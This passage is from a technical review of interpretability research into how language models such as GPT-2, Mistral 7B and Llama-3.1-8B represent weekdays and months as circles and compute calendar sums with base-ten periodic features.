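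The classifiers for remainders mod 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance even in the successful transformer. Gould and colleagues also got weak results for prime moduli, though they used a different model and first-MLP outputs instead of embeddings. The preference for ten seems to come from how people write numbers. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition in base 15, the classifiers succeeded for 3, 5 and 15 instead. Nothing similar in ordinary numerals would lead a model to develop a code of period seven.

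### Counting in DistilGPT-2

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2* (Teplica, 2023), a smaller study, connects the base-ten code to the GPT-2 family. It tested DistilGPT-2, a six-layer relative of GPT-2 small, on runs of 30 consecutive numbers written like " 147 148 149". The model predicted the next number almost perfectly.

The main patterns in the model's number embeddings repeat every ten numbers, on top of slower variation. Much of this repetition consists of spikes at multiples of ten. Given Fu and colleagues' results, the spikes could partly reflect how common round numbers are in text, so the embeddings alone are weak evidence of how the model counts.

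Teplica's ablations are better evidence. He replaced the outputs of selected heads with their outputs on a different run of numbers. With only six heads and the MLPs left intact, the model still got 86% of the predictions right. He then removed single neurons from the MLPs to find those that mattered most for counting. About a third of the top 0.5% mainly follow a period of ten; one in layer 1, for example, responds most to numbers ending in 1. Another third vary slowly across the number range. Several neurons have periods of 2, 2.5 or 5, which a last-digit feature would include, but it wouldn't include the period of about 26 found in others.

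Teplica calls this moderate evidence for periodic codes. The slow neurons make sense, because the last digit alone can't distinguish 34 from 44. The study covers only numbers, and runs of 30 give the model more context than a single day in a prompt, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons help with the calendar.

### Fitting a probe to the days themselves

The classifiers that failed on days had been trained on numbers. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) instead fitted probes directly to days and months in six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Their probe represents each item's place in the list with sine waves whose frequency, phase and strength are set by training. They trained it on six days and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each day in turn.

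In every model, the probe found the right place for six of the seven days and 11 of the 12 months, missing only the first item in each list, Monday and January. Reversing the lists moved the misses to Sunday and December, so the problem is probably how the probe handles position zero. The misses aren't evidence that these models store Monday differently from other days. The probe did worse on the words from "one" to "ten", placing between five and eight correctly.

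Days therefore have an orderly arrangement in these models, which a probe trained only on numbers can miss. But the frequencies were free to vary, and an orderly line or arc could also let the probe place a missing day correctly, so the result doesn't establish that Sunday lies next to Monday.

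## Circles for days and months inside a model

In a circular representation, Sunday lies as close to Monday as it does to Saturday. A logit table records what a component outputs, so it can't show how the model arranges the days in its activations. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a researcher has to project the activations onto a plane to see a circle. Choosing that plane with the calendar in mind is risky because, with only seven days, some projection will almost always put them in a circle.

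### Finding the plane with a sparse autoencoder

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to choose the planes. Two perpendicular directions can describe every point on a circle, but nearly every point needs both. Because training penalises active features, an autoencoder does better with many directions spread around the circle, each covering a short stretch. An autoencoder with ten features learned this arrangement when Engels and colleagues trained it on artificial points on a circle. Neighbouring directions point nearly the same way, so a circle should appear as a group of similar directions.

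For GPT-2 small, the procedure had five steps:

1. Take the roughly 25,000 directions that an existing autoencoder had learned for layer 7, and compute the angle between each pair.
2. Sort the directions into 1,000 clusters, so that similar directions end up together.
3. Run text through the model and rebuild each activation from the features of one cluster only, skipping tokens on which none of them is active.
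4. Find the principal components of the rebuilt vectors, which are the directions along which they vary most, and project the vectors onto consecutive pairs of components.
5. Test whether the points in each plane split into simpler features.

The third step removes whatever else the model stores about a token. None of the steps uses the calendar, although a person still has to recognise a circle in the plots.

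### Testing whether a plane splits into simpler features

A cloud of points in a plane may be just two unrelated features plotted against each other. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts a and b that are either independent or never active together. They give latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts. Separate directions for each breed of dog are an example of parts that are never active together.

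Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so two indices measure how close they come. The separability index is

S(f) = min over rotations of I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one coordinate reveals about the other. Engels and colleagues estimated it at 1,000 angles and kept the lowest value. A low index means that at some angle the two coordinates are almost independent.

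The mixture index is

M(f) = max over v and c of P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

where v is a direction, c is a shift, E is the average over the tokens on which the feature is active, and ε is 0.1. It is the largest share of points that fit into a thin straight band across the plane. A high index means that one coordinate is often close to zero, as it would be if the plane combined features that are active at different times.

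A feature that needs both dimensions should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. If the seven days form tight, equally common clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon, no band of the permitted width covers more than two corners, so the mixture index is 2/7, or about 0.29. Scrambling the order of the days around the heptagon would leave both indices unchanged. The indices help show that a plane holds a single feature, but the feature's order and shape need separate tests.

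### The circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B

In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues found three clusters whose points form a ring in calendar order, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. The ring is usually clearest in the plane of the second and third components. The first component mostly reflects how strongly the feature is active, which changes the ring's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

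Engels and colleagues found these clusters by looking at plots of about 500 of the 1,000, then checked how the indices ranked them. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th by the product of S and 1 − M, averaged over the planes. Another way of combining the two indices put the months at 105th and the other two at 8th and 12th. These ranks support the claim that the rings are hard to split, at least for days and years. They also mean that most of the top-ranked clusters were not interpretable rings, and Engels and colleagues say they don't know why they didn't find more.

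A similar search in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a larger open model, gave about 2,700 clusters. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 of them and again found rings for days and months, but no other clear cases. On these rings, tokens about the weekend fall between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" falls between December and January. In a later layer, "very early on" moves a day towards the previous one and "very late on" moves it towards the next. These positions are good evidence that the rings represent time, because the order of the days and months alone would not determine where "winter" or "very late" should go.

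### How much can seven points show?

With Monday fixed, the other six days can be arranged around a ring in 720 ways. Two of these are in calendar order, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 360 chance of being in calendar order. For twelve months, the chance is 1 in 19,958,400.

The ring of months is much stronger evidence than the ring of days, because a search is far less likely to find one by chance. Among 500 random arrangements of the days, there is a 75% chance that at least one is in calendar order. For 500 random arrangements of the months, the chance is about 1 in 40,000. In the search of GPT-2 small, the chance of an accidental ring of days was lower than 75%, because most of the 500 clusters have nothing to do with days.

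The odds also assume that nobody used the labels to choose the plane. Seven points normally span six dimensions, so a linear map can fit them to a circle in any order. Keeping only a few principal components reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. With five components, a linear fit of the seven days to a circle in random order still explains 83% (5/6) of the variance on average, and the same fit for the twelve months explains 45% (5/11).

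Rotating theoretical circles to fit a set of vectors produces some agreement even when there is no circle. The simplest safeguard is to repeat the whole fit with shuffled labels. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reports this check for month vectors derived from 17 million words of Wikipedia. After the rotation, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual month vectors was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the months were shuffled.

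Another safeguard is to leave out one day, fit the rest, and predict where the missing day belongs. Štefánik and colleagues did this with their sinusoidal probe, which missed only Monday and January. For a vector x, the probe gives position r the score

score(r) = Σ_k a_k sin(f_k r + φ_k) z_k, where z = Wx

and chooses the position with the highest score. Training sets the matrix W and each wave's strength a, frequency f and phase φ. An earlier probe, which started from a preset family of waves, found between three and seven of the days and between five and ten of the months, depending on the model. In the model where it found all seven days, Monday was among them, which supports the view that the newer probe's failure on Monday comes from the probe and not from the model.

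These results are the best held-out scores for each model, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. To test specifically for a cycle, a researcher could fix the main wave at one turn per seven days and leave out Sunday. Sunday would fall midway between Saturday and Monday if the days form a circle, or beyond Saturday if they form a line.

### A closed circle or a bent line

Points along a bent line can also appear in calendar order around a ring, but the gap between the last item and the first distinguishes the line from a true ring. The table below shows the size of this gap for seven evenly spaced days on four shapes, as a share of the round trip from Monday through the week and back to Monday. Distances are straight lines between neighbouring points.

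| Shape | Gap from Sunday to Monday, share of round trip | Gap relative to an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|
| Full circle | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| Three quarters of a circle | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| Half circle | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| Straight line | 0.50 | 6.0 |

A small gap is necessary for a circle but doesn't prove there is one, because the gap would also be 0.14 if all the days were equally far apart. On a circle, days on opposite sides must be further apart than neighbours, so Monday should be about 2.2 times as far from Thursday as from Sunday.

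The years in GPT-2 small lie on a bent line that doesn't lead from 1999 back to 1900, although Engels and colleagues call their arrangement circular and a flat plot makes them look like part of a ring. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) treat the same activations as an open curve. They linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the distance from 1900 to every year along these links. The order of the years by this distance has a rank correlation of 0.97 or more with their true order. On a closed ring, the distance would rise until about 1950 and then fall, so the correlation would be close to zero.

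A flat plot can also make two days look much closer than they are. When Modell and colleagues plotted the day and month rings of Mistral 7B in three dimensions, the points moved up and down along the third component. The distance between two days should therefore be measured in the full space.

### Spacing in Gemma 2 2B

One comparison used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 26 layers, on questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" Averaging the activations for each answer gives seven points, and a smooth closed curve passes through them in order. This ring concerns the answer rather than the day in the question, because the activations were taken at the last token, where the model is about to give the answer.

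The normalised arc length is the length of the curve between two neighbouring days divided by the length of the whole curve. With even spacing, every arc would be 1/7, or 0.143. In the activations, the longest arc was 0.254 and the shortest was 0.046. The longest is probably from Thursday to Friday and the shortest from Friday to Saturday, since the activations for Friday, Saturday and Sunday are also unusually similar. If so, the arc from Sunday back to Monday is 0.151, so the ring closes even though its spacing is uneven.

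Modell and colleagues give a reason to measure along the curve. They prove that if the cosine similarity of nearby points depends only on how far apart the concepts are, length along the curve is proportional to the distance between the concepts, however the curve bends. Their theorem concerns continuous curves, so it applies only loosely to seven separate days. If it holds roughly, the uneven arcs mean that Gemma represents some consecutive days as farther apart than others.

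The same comparison included features from a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network that approximates a model's MLPs. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The days also formed a ring in these features, but this adds little independent evidence because the features came from multiplying the same activations by a matrix, which would normally preserve the order of a ring.

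In the raw activations, every pair of days had a cosine similarity close to one, while the transcoder features gave clearly different values. Most of this contrast came from a large vector that all seven days share. With the average subtracted, the activations also showed weak similarity between neighbouring days and strongly negative similarity between distant days. The transcoder features still had the tidiest pattern, with positive values for all neighbours and negative values for all other pairs.

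The transcoder arcs ranged from 0.088 to 0.280, with about the same standard deviation as the activation arcs, so their spacing was not clearly more even. Their sum is 1.03 instead of 1, which means at least one published value must be wrong. The model's output probabilities had the most even spacing, with arcs from 0.097 to 0.182.

### Why ordinary text produces circles

A model could develop a ring of months simply because of how people write. Texts that mention January often mention February too, and seldom July. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work out what follows if the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. For words i and j, they measure the association as

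M(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. The value is positive if the words occur together more often than independent words would.

Simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate this matrix, so their main components are its leading eigenvectors. If the association depends only on calendar distance, the part of the matrix for the months is circulant, and its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. If the association also falls smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The two strongest components are then the sine and cosine waves with one cycle per year, which place the months on a circle.

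An invented example for the week shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a day's association with itself is 1, and that it halves with each day of distance, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The eigenvalues for one, two and three turns per week are then

λ₁ = 1.29, λ₂ = 0.48, λ₃ = 0.36

so the slowest circle has 61% of the variance between days. Nothing in this example does any arithmetic. The faster waves explain why such rings bend through further dimensions, as Modell and colleagues saw in Mistral 7B.

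The assumption about distance holds well for months. In the Wikipedia text that Storan and colleagues used, the average association at each distance accounts for 87% of the variance among individual pairs of months. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted closed loop for months both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside Gemma 2 2B. They also found the open curve that the same theory predicts for years, which have a first and a last item.

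"May" is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the components of the word embeddings. In Gemma, where the prompt makes clear that the word is a month, the ring of months becomes rounder from layer to layer. The theory doesn't cover this use of context, because it applies to embeddings that give each word a single vector.

The ring doesn't depend on texts that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues replaced every association between two months with the value expected for independent words, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a ring. Other words can place the months because many of them are seasonal. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

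Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, first found a circle of months without training a model. They recorded in a table which of 10,000 common words appear in each passage of a Wikipedia collection, kept only the twelve columns for months, and computed the principal components. The first two components show the circle. An autoencoder trained to compress all 10,000 columns into 1,000 numbers also produced a circle.

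In small autoencoders trained on twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations, the features formed a circle when fewer than six dimensions were available. With six to ten dimensions they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve each had its own direction. So the circle partly reflects a shortage of dimensions, and a model with enough of them could represent the same data without a circle. This is only suggestive for language models, where other factors also keep related words close together.

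This theory is less certain to hold for days than for months. Karkada and colleagues tested it on months, years and US states. The uneven arcs in Gemma suggest that the weekend may break the symmetry, since words that occur with Friday, Saturday and Sunday would draw those days together. In that case, the theory can still predict an unevenly spaced ring.

### Does the model compute with the circle?

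If word counts alone can produce a ring, finding one in a model is weak evidence that the model uses it to calculate. GPT-2 small, for example, has rings for both days and months but can't do sums with either. Engels and colleagues gave it prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and counted an answer as correct if the right day scored above the other six. The model got 8 of 49 day sums and 10 of 144 month sums right, while random guessing would get about 7 and 12.

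The ring could still matter for succession, which GPT-2 small performs correctly on all seven "tomorrow" prompts. Head 9.1 reads the residual stream at the day's token position, two layers after the ring appears. The logit lens does not recover the day at that point, and the ring could plausibly encode it. But the stream could also represent each day with its own direction. Distinguishing these two possibilities requires changing the position on the ring while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

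Later layers can learn to use a ring even if its origin is statistical. Engels and colleagues report that changing the rings in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changes the models' answers to calendar sums.

A circle's frequency may help show where it came from. Text statistics favour the slowest wave, which makes one turn per week or year. The small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition mod 113 learned frequencies such as 14 and 35, because addition alone favours no frequency. If the strongest circle for days made two or three turns per week, text statistics would be an unlikely explanation. The circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B make one turn, as we would expect from text statistics whether or not the models calculate with them.

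## Which arithmetic answers "three days after Friday"

The "tomorrow" prompts vary only the day, but the answer to "three days after Friday" also depends on the number of days. Engels and colleagues tested three models on such sums. The prompt for days was "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and the one for months was "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". The prompts paired every day with offsets from one to seven, and every month with offsets from one to twelve.

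| Model | Day sums right, of 49 | Month sums right, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 does no better than guessing. It can't add offsets other than one when the question is worded this way. Whether it can still find the successor is unclear from these totals, because a model that always gave the next day or month would also get 7 day questions and 12 month questions right.

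The wording of the question matters a lot, at least for larger models. Feucht and colleagues later tried three wordings of the day question on Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy ranged from 41% to 95%. For months it ranged from 19% to 81%. GPT-2 might therefore do better with another prompt, although there is little reason to expect this, since it scored at chance.

For three days from Friday, Llama 3 8B outputs Tuesday instead of Monday. All 20 of its wrong day answers are Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, and three of these errors are on the seven sums with an offset of one. Since the model got 143 month sums right, the errors look more like a bias toward midweek days on this prompt than an inability to add.

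Thirteen of Mistral's 18 wrong days are one day early, and 17 of its 19 wrong months are one month early. It missed all seven day sums with an offset of seven, and 13 of its month errors have an offset of seven or eleven. Part of its difficulty may therefore come from how it handles particular number words.

Both larger models failed on written modular sums such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so the method they use for days isn't a general ability to do modular addition when prompted.

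### Moving a day around the circle

To find out whether the larger models use their rings of days and months, Engels and colleagues changed the rings while the models ran. They worked at the position of the day's token:

1. Collect the residual stream there for all prompts and find its five strongest principal components.
2. Fit a linear map P from these five numbers to the day's ideal place on a circle, (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).
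3. Choose a different day d′ and move the stream to the ideal point for d′.
4. Set everything outside this plane to its average over all prompts, and run the remaining layers.

In symbols, the new vector is

x* = x̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (circle(d′) − P W x̄)

where x̄ is the average vector, W extracts the five components, and the pseudoinverse P⁺ turns a point in the plane back into five numbers. (The published formula has x̄ in place of P W x̄, presumably as shorthand, since the subtraction would otherwise mix vectors of different lengths.)

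The fourth step removes other traces of the original day, which later layers could use to undo the change. This makes the test demanding, because two numbers must then supply all the information about the day that those layers get from this position. The numbers are calculated from a formula, not taken from a run on another prompt.

The first of three baselines replaced the whole vector with the vector from a prompt about the new day, which sets an upper limit on the effect. The second replaced only the five components, and the third replaced the vector with the average. The measure was the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day, averaged over 294 trials for days and 1,584 for months. A negative value means the new answer had the higher logit on average.

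In the early layers of both models, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole vector. It usually worked better than replacing the five components, but this comparison favours the circle because the five-component version leaves traces of the old day elsewhere in the vector. In layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference for days was −2.58, or odds of about 13 to 1 for the new answer. The effect weakens at layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last position.

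Using the labels to fit a circle can make one appear where none exists. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the test in the plane their sparse autoencoder had found in layer 8. They still used the labels to fit the circle, but two dimensions leave less freedom than five. The difference was −2.01. When they applied both circles to layer 6 without refitting, the difference was still −2.32 for the one in the autoencoder's plane, while the one fitted to the five components had no effect (0.03). The autoencoder's plane thus seems closer to something the model uses in several layers.

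They also tried points off the circle, at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the normal radius. The results suggest that the angle encodes the day in layer 5 of Mistral.

Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. They also examined layer 25 of Mistral at the last position, where the model gives its answer, and subtracted everything that a regression could predict from the day alone or the offset alone. What remained formed a clear circle, ordered by the answer. They suggested that late MLPs may compute the answer with trigonometry, as the clock and pizza networks do.

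The interventions are good evidence that later layers get the starting day from the circle, but much weaker evidence that the model adds by rotating it. A later layer could recognise each of the seven angles, replace it with a number and add the offset to that number, and every trial would give the same result. The ring of answers doesn't distinguish between these methods, because text statistics alone could arrange the days in a ring once the model has worked out which day to output.

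### Where the day and the offset meet

Feucht and colleagues traced the computation further in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions like "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about days and about hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums such as "6+8=". The calendar offsets went up to two full cycles. In the table below, Monday and January count as 1, and the last two columns cover all of these offsets.

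| Task | Offsets within one cycle | Offsets in the second cycle | Sums that don't wrap | Sums that wrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 49% | 100% | 55% |
| Days | 92% | 51% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 45% | 100% | 61% |

For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered all 66 month sums that stay within the year, but only 52 of the 78 that pass December (67%). The difference is small for days, with 20 of 21 correct within the week and 25 of 28 correct past its end. A model that added by rotating around a circle should answer "four months after November" as accurately as "four months after January". The month results therefore suggest that the model uses an order with a beginning and an end. However, sums that wrap also tend to have larger offsets, which might explain some of the gap.

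To find where the inputs combine, Feucht and colleagues used interchange interventions, which copy part of the model's internal state from one prompt into another. Suppose they copy part of the state from a prompt asking for six months after October into one asking for two months after April. If that part holds only the starting month, the model should answer December, two months after October.

They had to find out which part to copy. Distributed alignment search learns a small subspace of the residual stream for this purpose. The intervention is

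h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where h_o is the stream vector from the original prompt and h_c is the one from the other prompt. R is a matrix with 4,096 rows and k perpendicular columns of length one. Rᵀ reads k coordinates from each vector, and R writes the difference back, which leaves the rest of h_o unchanged. Training adjusts only R, with the model's weights frozen, to make the predicted answer as probable as possible. The score is the share of held-out pairs of prompts for which the model gives that answer.

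Feucht and colleagues trained separate subspaces for the starting item, the offset and the answer, at the last position and after every attention layer and MLP. The best results in layer 18 were:

| Task | Starting item, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Days | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
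| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The score for the starting month falls by about 80 points after MLP 18, so the two inputs are separate just before this MLP but not just after it. Swapping whole vectors gave consistent results for the earlier steps. The offset reaches the last position at layer 15, and the day seems to follow by layer 18.

These high scores show where the information is, but not what form it takes. Feucht and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly, about 70 for days. They drew 4,096 pairs from these prompts, so nearly every prompt in the test pairs must also have appeared in training pairs. The subspaces for days have eight dimensions, enough to give each of the seven days its own direction.

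Feucht and colleagues also searched for circles, using the five-component method of Engels and colleagues. At the position of the starting day or month, they found a circle throughout the layers. At the last position, they couldn't reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, although the answer can be swapped from layer 18. This suggests that the answer is present before it forms a circle. But the method could have missed a circle outside the five strongest components, and Engels and colleagues found theirs only after subtracting the effects of the day and the offset.

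### Swapping sums between addition and the calendar

A more direct test is to copy a sum from one task into another. Feucht and colleagues combined the answer subspaces of two tasks and copied the contents of the combined subspace from an addition prompt into a calendar prompt. If the model computes an ordinary sum before answering a calendar prompt, the state from "6+8=" should make it answer February to any question about months, because 14 is two more than 12.

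It did so about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without any intervention. Across the three calendar tasks, the predicted answer appeared at least 40% of the time at layer 18. For months and days, the model didn't output the number itself.

In the reverse direction, copying the state from "six months after August" into an addition prompt yields 14. March can come from a sum of 3 or 15, and prompts with these two sums yield different numbers after the transfer. A mechanism that added modulo 12 directly would not be expected to distinguish them. The transfer produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never made a month more probable.

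That figure includes cases where the model answered 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds when it works with calendar words, since calendar problems never require them. A code made only of waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 would also confuse 14 with 114, because the two numbers differ by 100, which is a multiple of every period.

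The results for weekdays are less tidy. With Monday as 1, Friday is 5, and three days after Friday should give 8. The transferred sums came out four too high, so this one would be 12. If the model numbers Monday as 5 and Friday as 9, then 9 + 3 = 12, which is seven more than Monday's number and so is Monday again. Feucht and colleagues used this shifted numbering for transfers in both directions, and it predicted the results reasonably well. They don't claim to understand the shift, but they suspect that weekdays have no standard numbering in the way months do.

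Because the shift was chosen after looking at the results, the transfers for days are weaker evidence than those for months.

### August plus six, one circle at a time

The next question is how the model represents a sum such as 14. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition, two for each period T, to output

sin(2π(a + b)/T) and cos(2π(a + b)/T)

At layer 18, periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out, with a broader signal around 50 and 100. Although the probes were not trained on months or days, they also detected circles with base-ten periods in calendar prompts.

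On the circle of period ten, August is 8, at 288 degrees, and six is at 216 degrees. The angles add up to 504 degrees, a full turn plus 144, which is the position of 4. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) had already proposed this kind of clock for plain addition. The table shows the same step for each circle.

| Period | August (8) | Six | Sum on this circle | Sums up to 24 that fit |
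|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All even numbers |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4, 14, 24 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 14 |

Periods 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit. A sum ending in 4 could be 4, 14 or 24, which correspond to April, February and December, so the model needs something else to tell them apart. A circle of period 20 would separate 4 from 14. Feucht and colleagues included periods 20 and 50 when they changed the sums of month prompts, but they report that only periods up to ten overlap strongly with the answer subspace for months. How the model separates 4 from 14 is therefore less certain than how it finds the last digit.

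The model's small periods leave out a lot, but they separate adjacent numbers more clearly than its period of 100 does. On a circle of period 100, 13 and 14 are only 3.6 degrees apart, while on a circle of period two they are 180 degrees apart.

To test whether the model uses these circles, the researchers moved a prompt to a different sum n′. For each period, they kept the direction of the two probes, measured the original radius r, and set the new coordinates to

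10r · (cos(2πn′/T), sin(2πn′/T))

For example, in "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July, so changing the sum to 6 should give June. On average, the answers followed the new sum in all the tasks. This is good evidence that the circles affect the answer, since the probes came from addition alone.

The factor of ten is a serious qualification because it makes the circles far larger than they ever are in normal use. The method also fails on some prompts. It worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire, the company behind the research, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason in its post about the study, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

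For days, the best results came from counting Saturday as 0. This is consistent with the numbering in which Monday is 5, because Saturday is then 10, and the probes for days used only periods of 2, 5 and 10, which can't distinguish 10 from 0. These periods also can't distinguish 6 from 16, which would be Tuesday and Friday in this numbering, so the model must get part of the answer from elsewhere.

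### Twenty-eight neurons

Unlike a head with fixed attention, an MLP can combine the day with an arbitrary offset. In Llama-3.1-8B, each MLP neuron computes

SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

where h is the input, g and u are two learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function that mostly suppresses negative numbers. The neuron then adds its own output vector to the stream, scaled by this product. If g reads the day and u reads the offset, the product depends on the combination.

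Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in MLP 18 that write into the answer subspace for addition. They kept the 28, out of about 14,000, that scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. By the same measure, 16 neurons mattered for months and 15 for days, and all of these were among the 28.

The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle of its own period. One neuron with period five has a gate that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five. Its other factor responds to offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on, so the product of the two is large for sums that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons split the two inputs between their factors in this way, and the others respond to both inputs in both factors. Each group's outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum's place on the circle.

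Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a rival view of arithmetic in language models, by Nikankin and colleagues, in which specific neurons implement a collection of heuristics rather than a definite algorithm. The two views are closer than they sound, because neurons that each look like a heuristic, such as those that respond to multiples of five, here produce an angle as a group.

Ablations measure how much these neurons matter. "Only the 28" means setting every other neuron in MLP 18 to zero. The calendar rows cover offsets within one cycle. The unablated scores differ slightly from those above.

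| Task | No ablation | Only the 28 | Without the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Removing the other 99.8% of the layer's neurons lowers the score for days by only two points, so the 28 provide almost everything this MLP contributes to the answer. The table doesn't show that 28 neurons can do a calendar sum alone, because the rest of the network was still running. They need earlier layers to supply the day and the offset, and later layers to turn the sum into a word.

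Without the 28 neurons, the model still gets 41% of the day sums right, nearly three times the chance rate, so it must get some answers another way, such as from memorised pairs or neurons in other layers. For addition, most of the drop from 95% to 86% comes from sums of two large numbers, which suggests the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

In a smaller ablation of a single period, Feucht and colleagues set to zero only the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even. Probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. One would expect these errors if the circle of period two sharpens an otherwise imprecise position.

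### A circle at the day and a sum at the end

The two studies mostly examine different places in the model. Mistral 7B and both Llama models have 32 layers, so their layer numbers are roughly comparable.

| Position | Layers | What it holds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting day or month | Early layers to about 17 | A circle of days or months | Engels and colleagues change the angle and the answer changes |
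| Last position | 15 to 18 | The offset, then the starting item | Both studies swap activations between prompts |
| Last position | 18 | An ordinary sum, in base ten | Feucht and colleagues move it to and from addition |
| Last position | 22 to 25 | A circle of answers | Both studies find it, but neither changes it |

The circle at the starting day can therefore affect the answer even if the addition happens elsewhere. If we turn it from Friday to Saturday, the later layers receive a different day, convert it to a different number and produce a different sum. The intervention changes the answer because the circle identifies the input, just as changing a digit entered into a calculator changes the result without showing how the calculator adds.

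This makes it unlikely that Llama-3.1-8B adds by rotating around a circle of days or months, mainly because the transfers between tasks show sums above 12, which a circle of twelve months couldn't represent. The model does seem to add angles, which partly fits the idea that circles are the basic unit of computation, but it uses periods of 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12.

Feucht and colleagues didn't test Mistral, and they caution that the mechanism may not generalise beyond Llama-3.1-8B. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found a circular code for each decimal digit in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Both models have a suitable number code, but that doesn't show that they use it for the calendar. Moving a sum from an addition prompt into a calendar prompt would test this directly in Mistral.

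### From 14 to February

Nobody has explained how the model converts a sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues observed this step and left the mechanism to later work. The model also seems to fail most often here. When it gets a month prompt wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it often has the correct sum (30) but doesn't convert it to the correct month (June). The state from such prompts still produced the correct sum in an addition prompt in 63% of trials.

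Accuracy falls as the sums get larger, from 100% for sums up to 12 to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. A learned list of pairs, such as 13 and January, would produce this decline if its entries were weaker for larger and rarer sums. A method of subtracting 12 would also produce it if the method became unreliable when it had to run twice, so the accuracies don't distinguish between the two explanations.

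Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tried to fix the same model's errors. They extended the month sums to 96, a range on which the original model gets 36.3% right. They then fine-tuned the model on sums up to 24 with a low-rank adapter, a small trainable addition to the weights. Accuracy over the whole range rose to 71.9%, with gains on sums from 25 to 36, which were not in the training data. The base-ten circles for the sum became clearer at layer 18, while those with other periods hardly changed.

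In another version, they trained the adapter only to move the starting month and the offset closer to ideal positions on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20, without training on the answers. This reached 73.3%, which supports the view that base-ten circles are closely tied to how the model does these sums.

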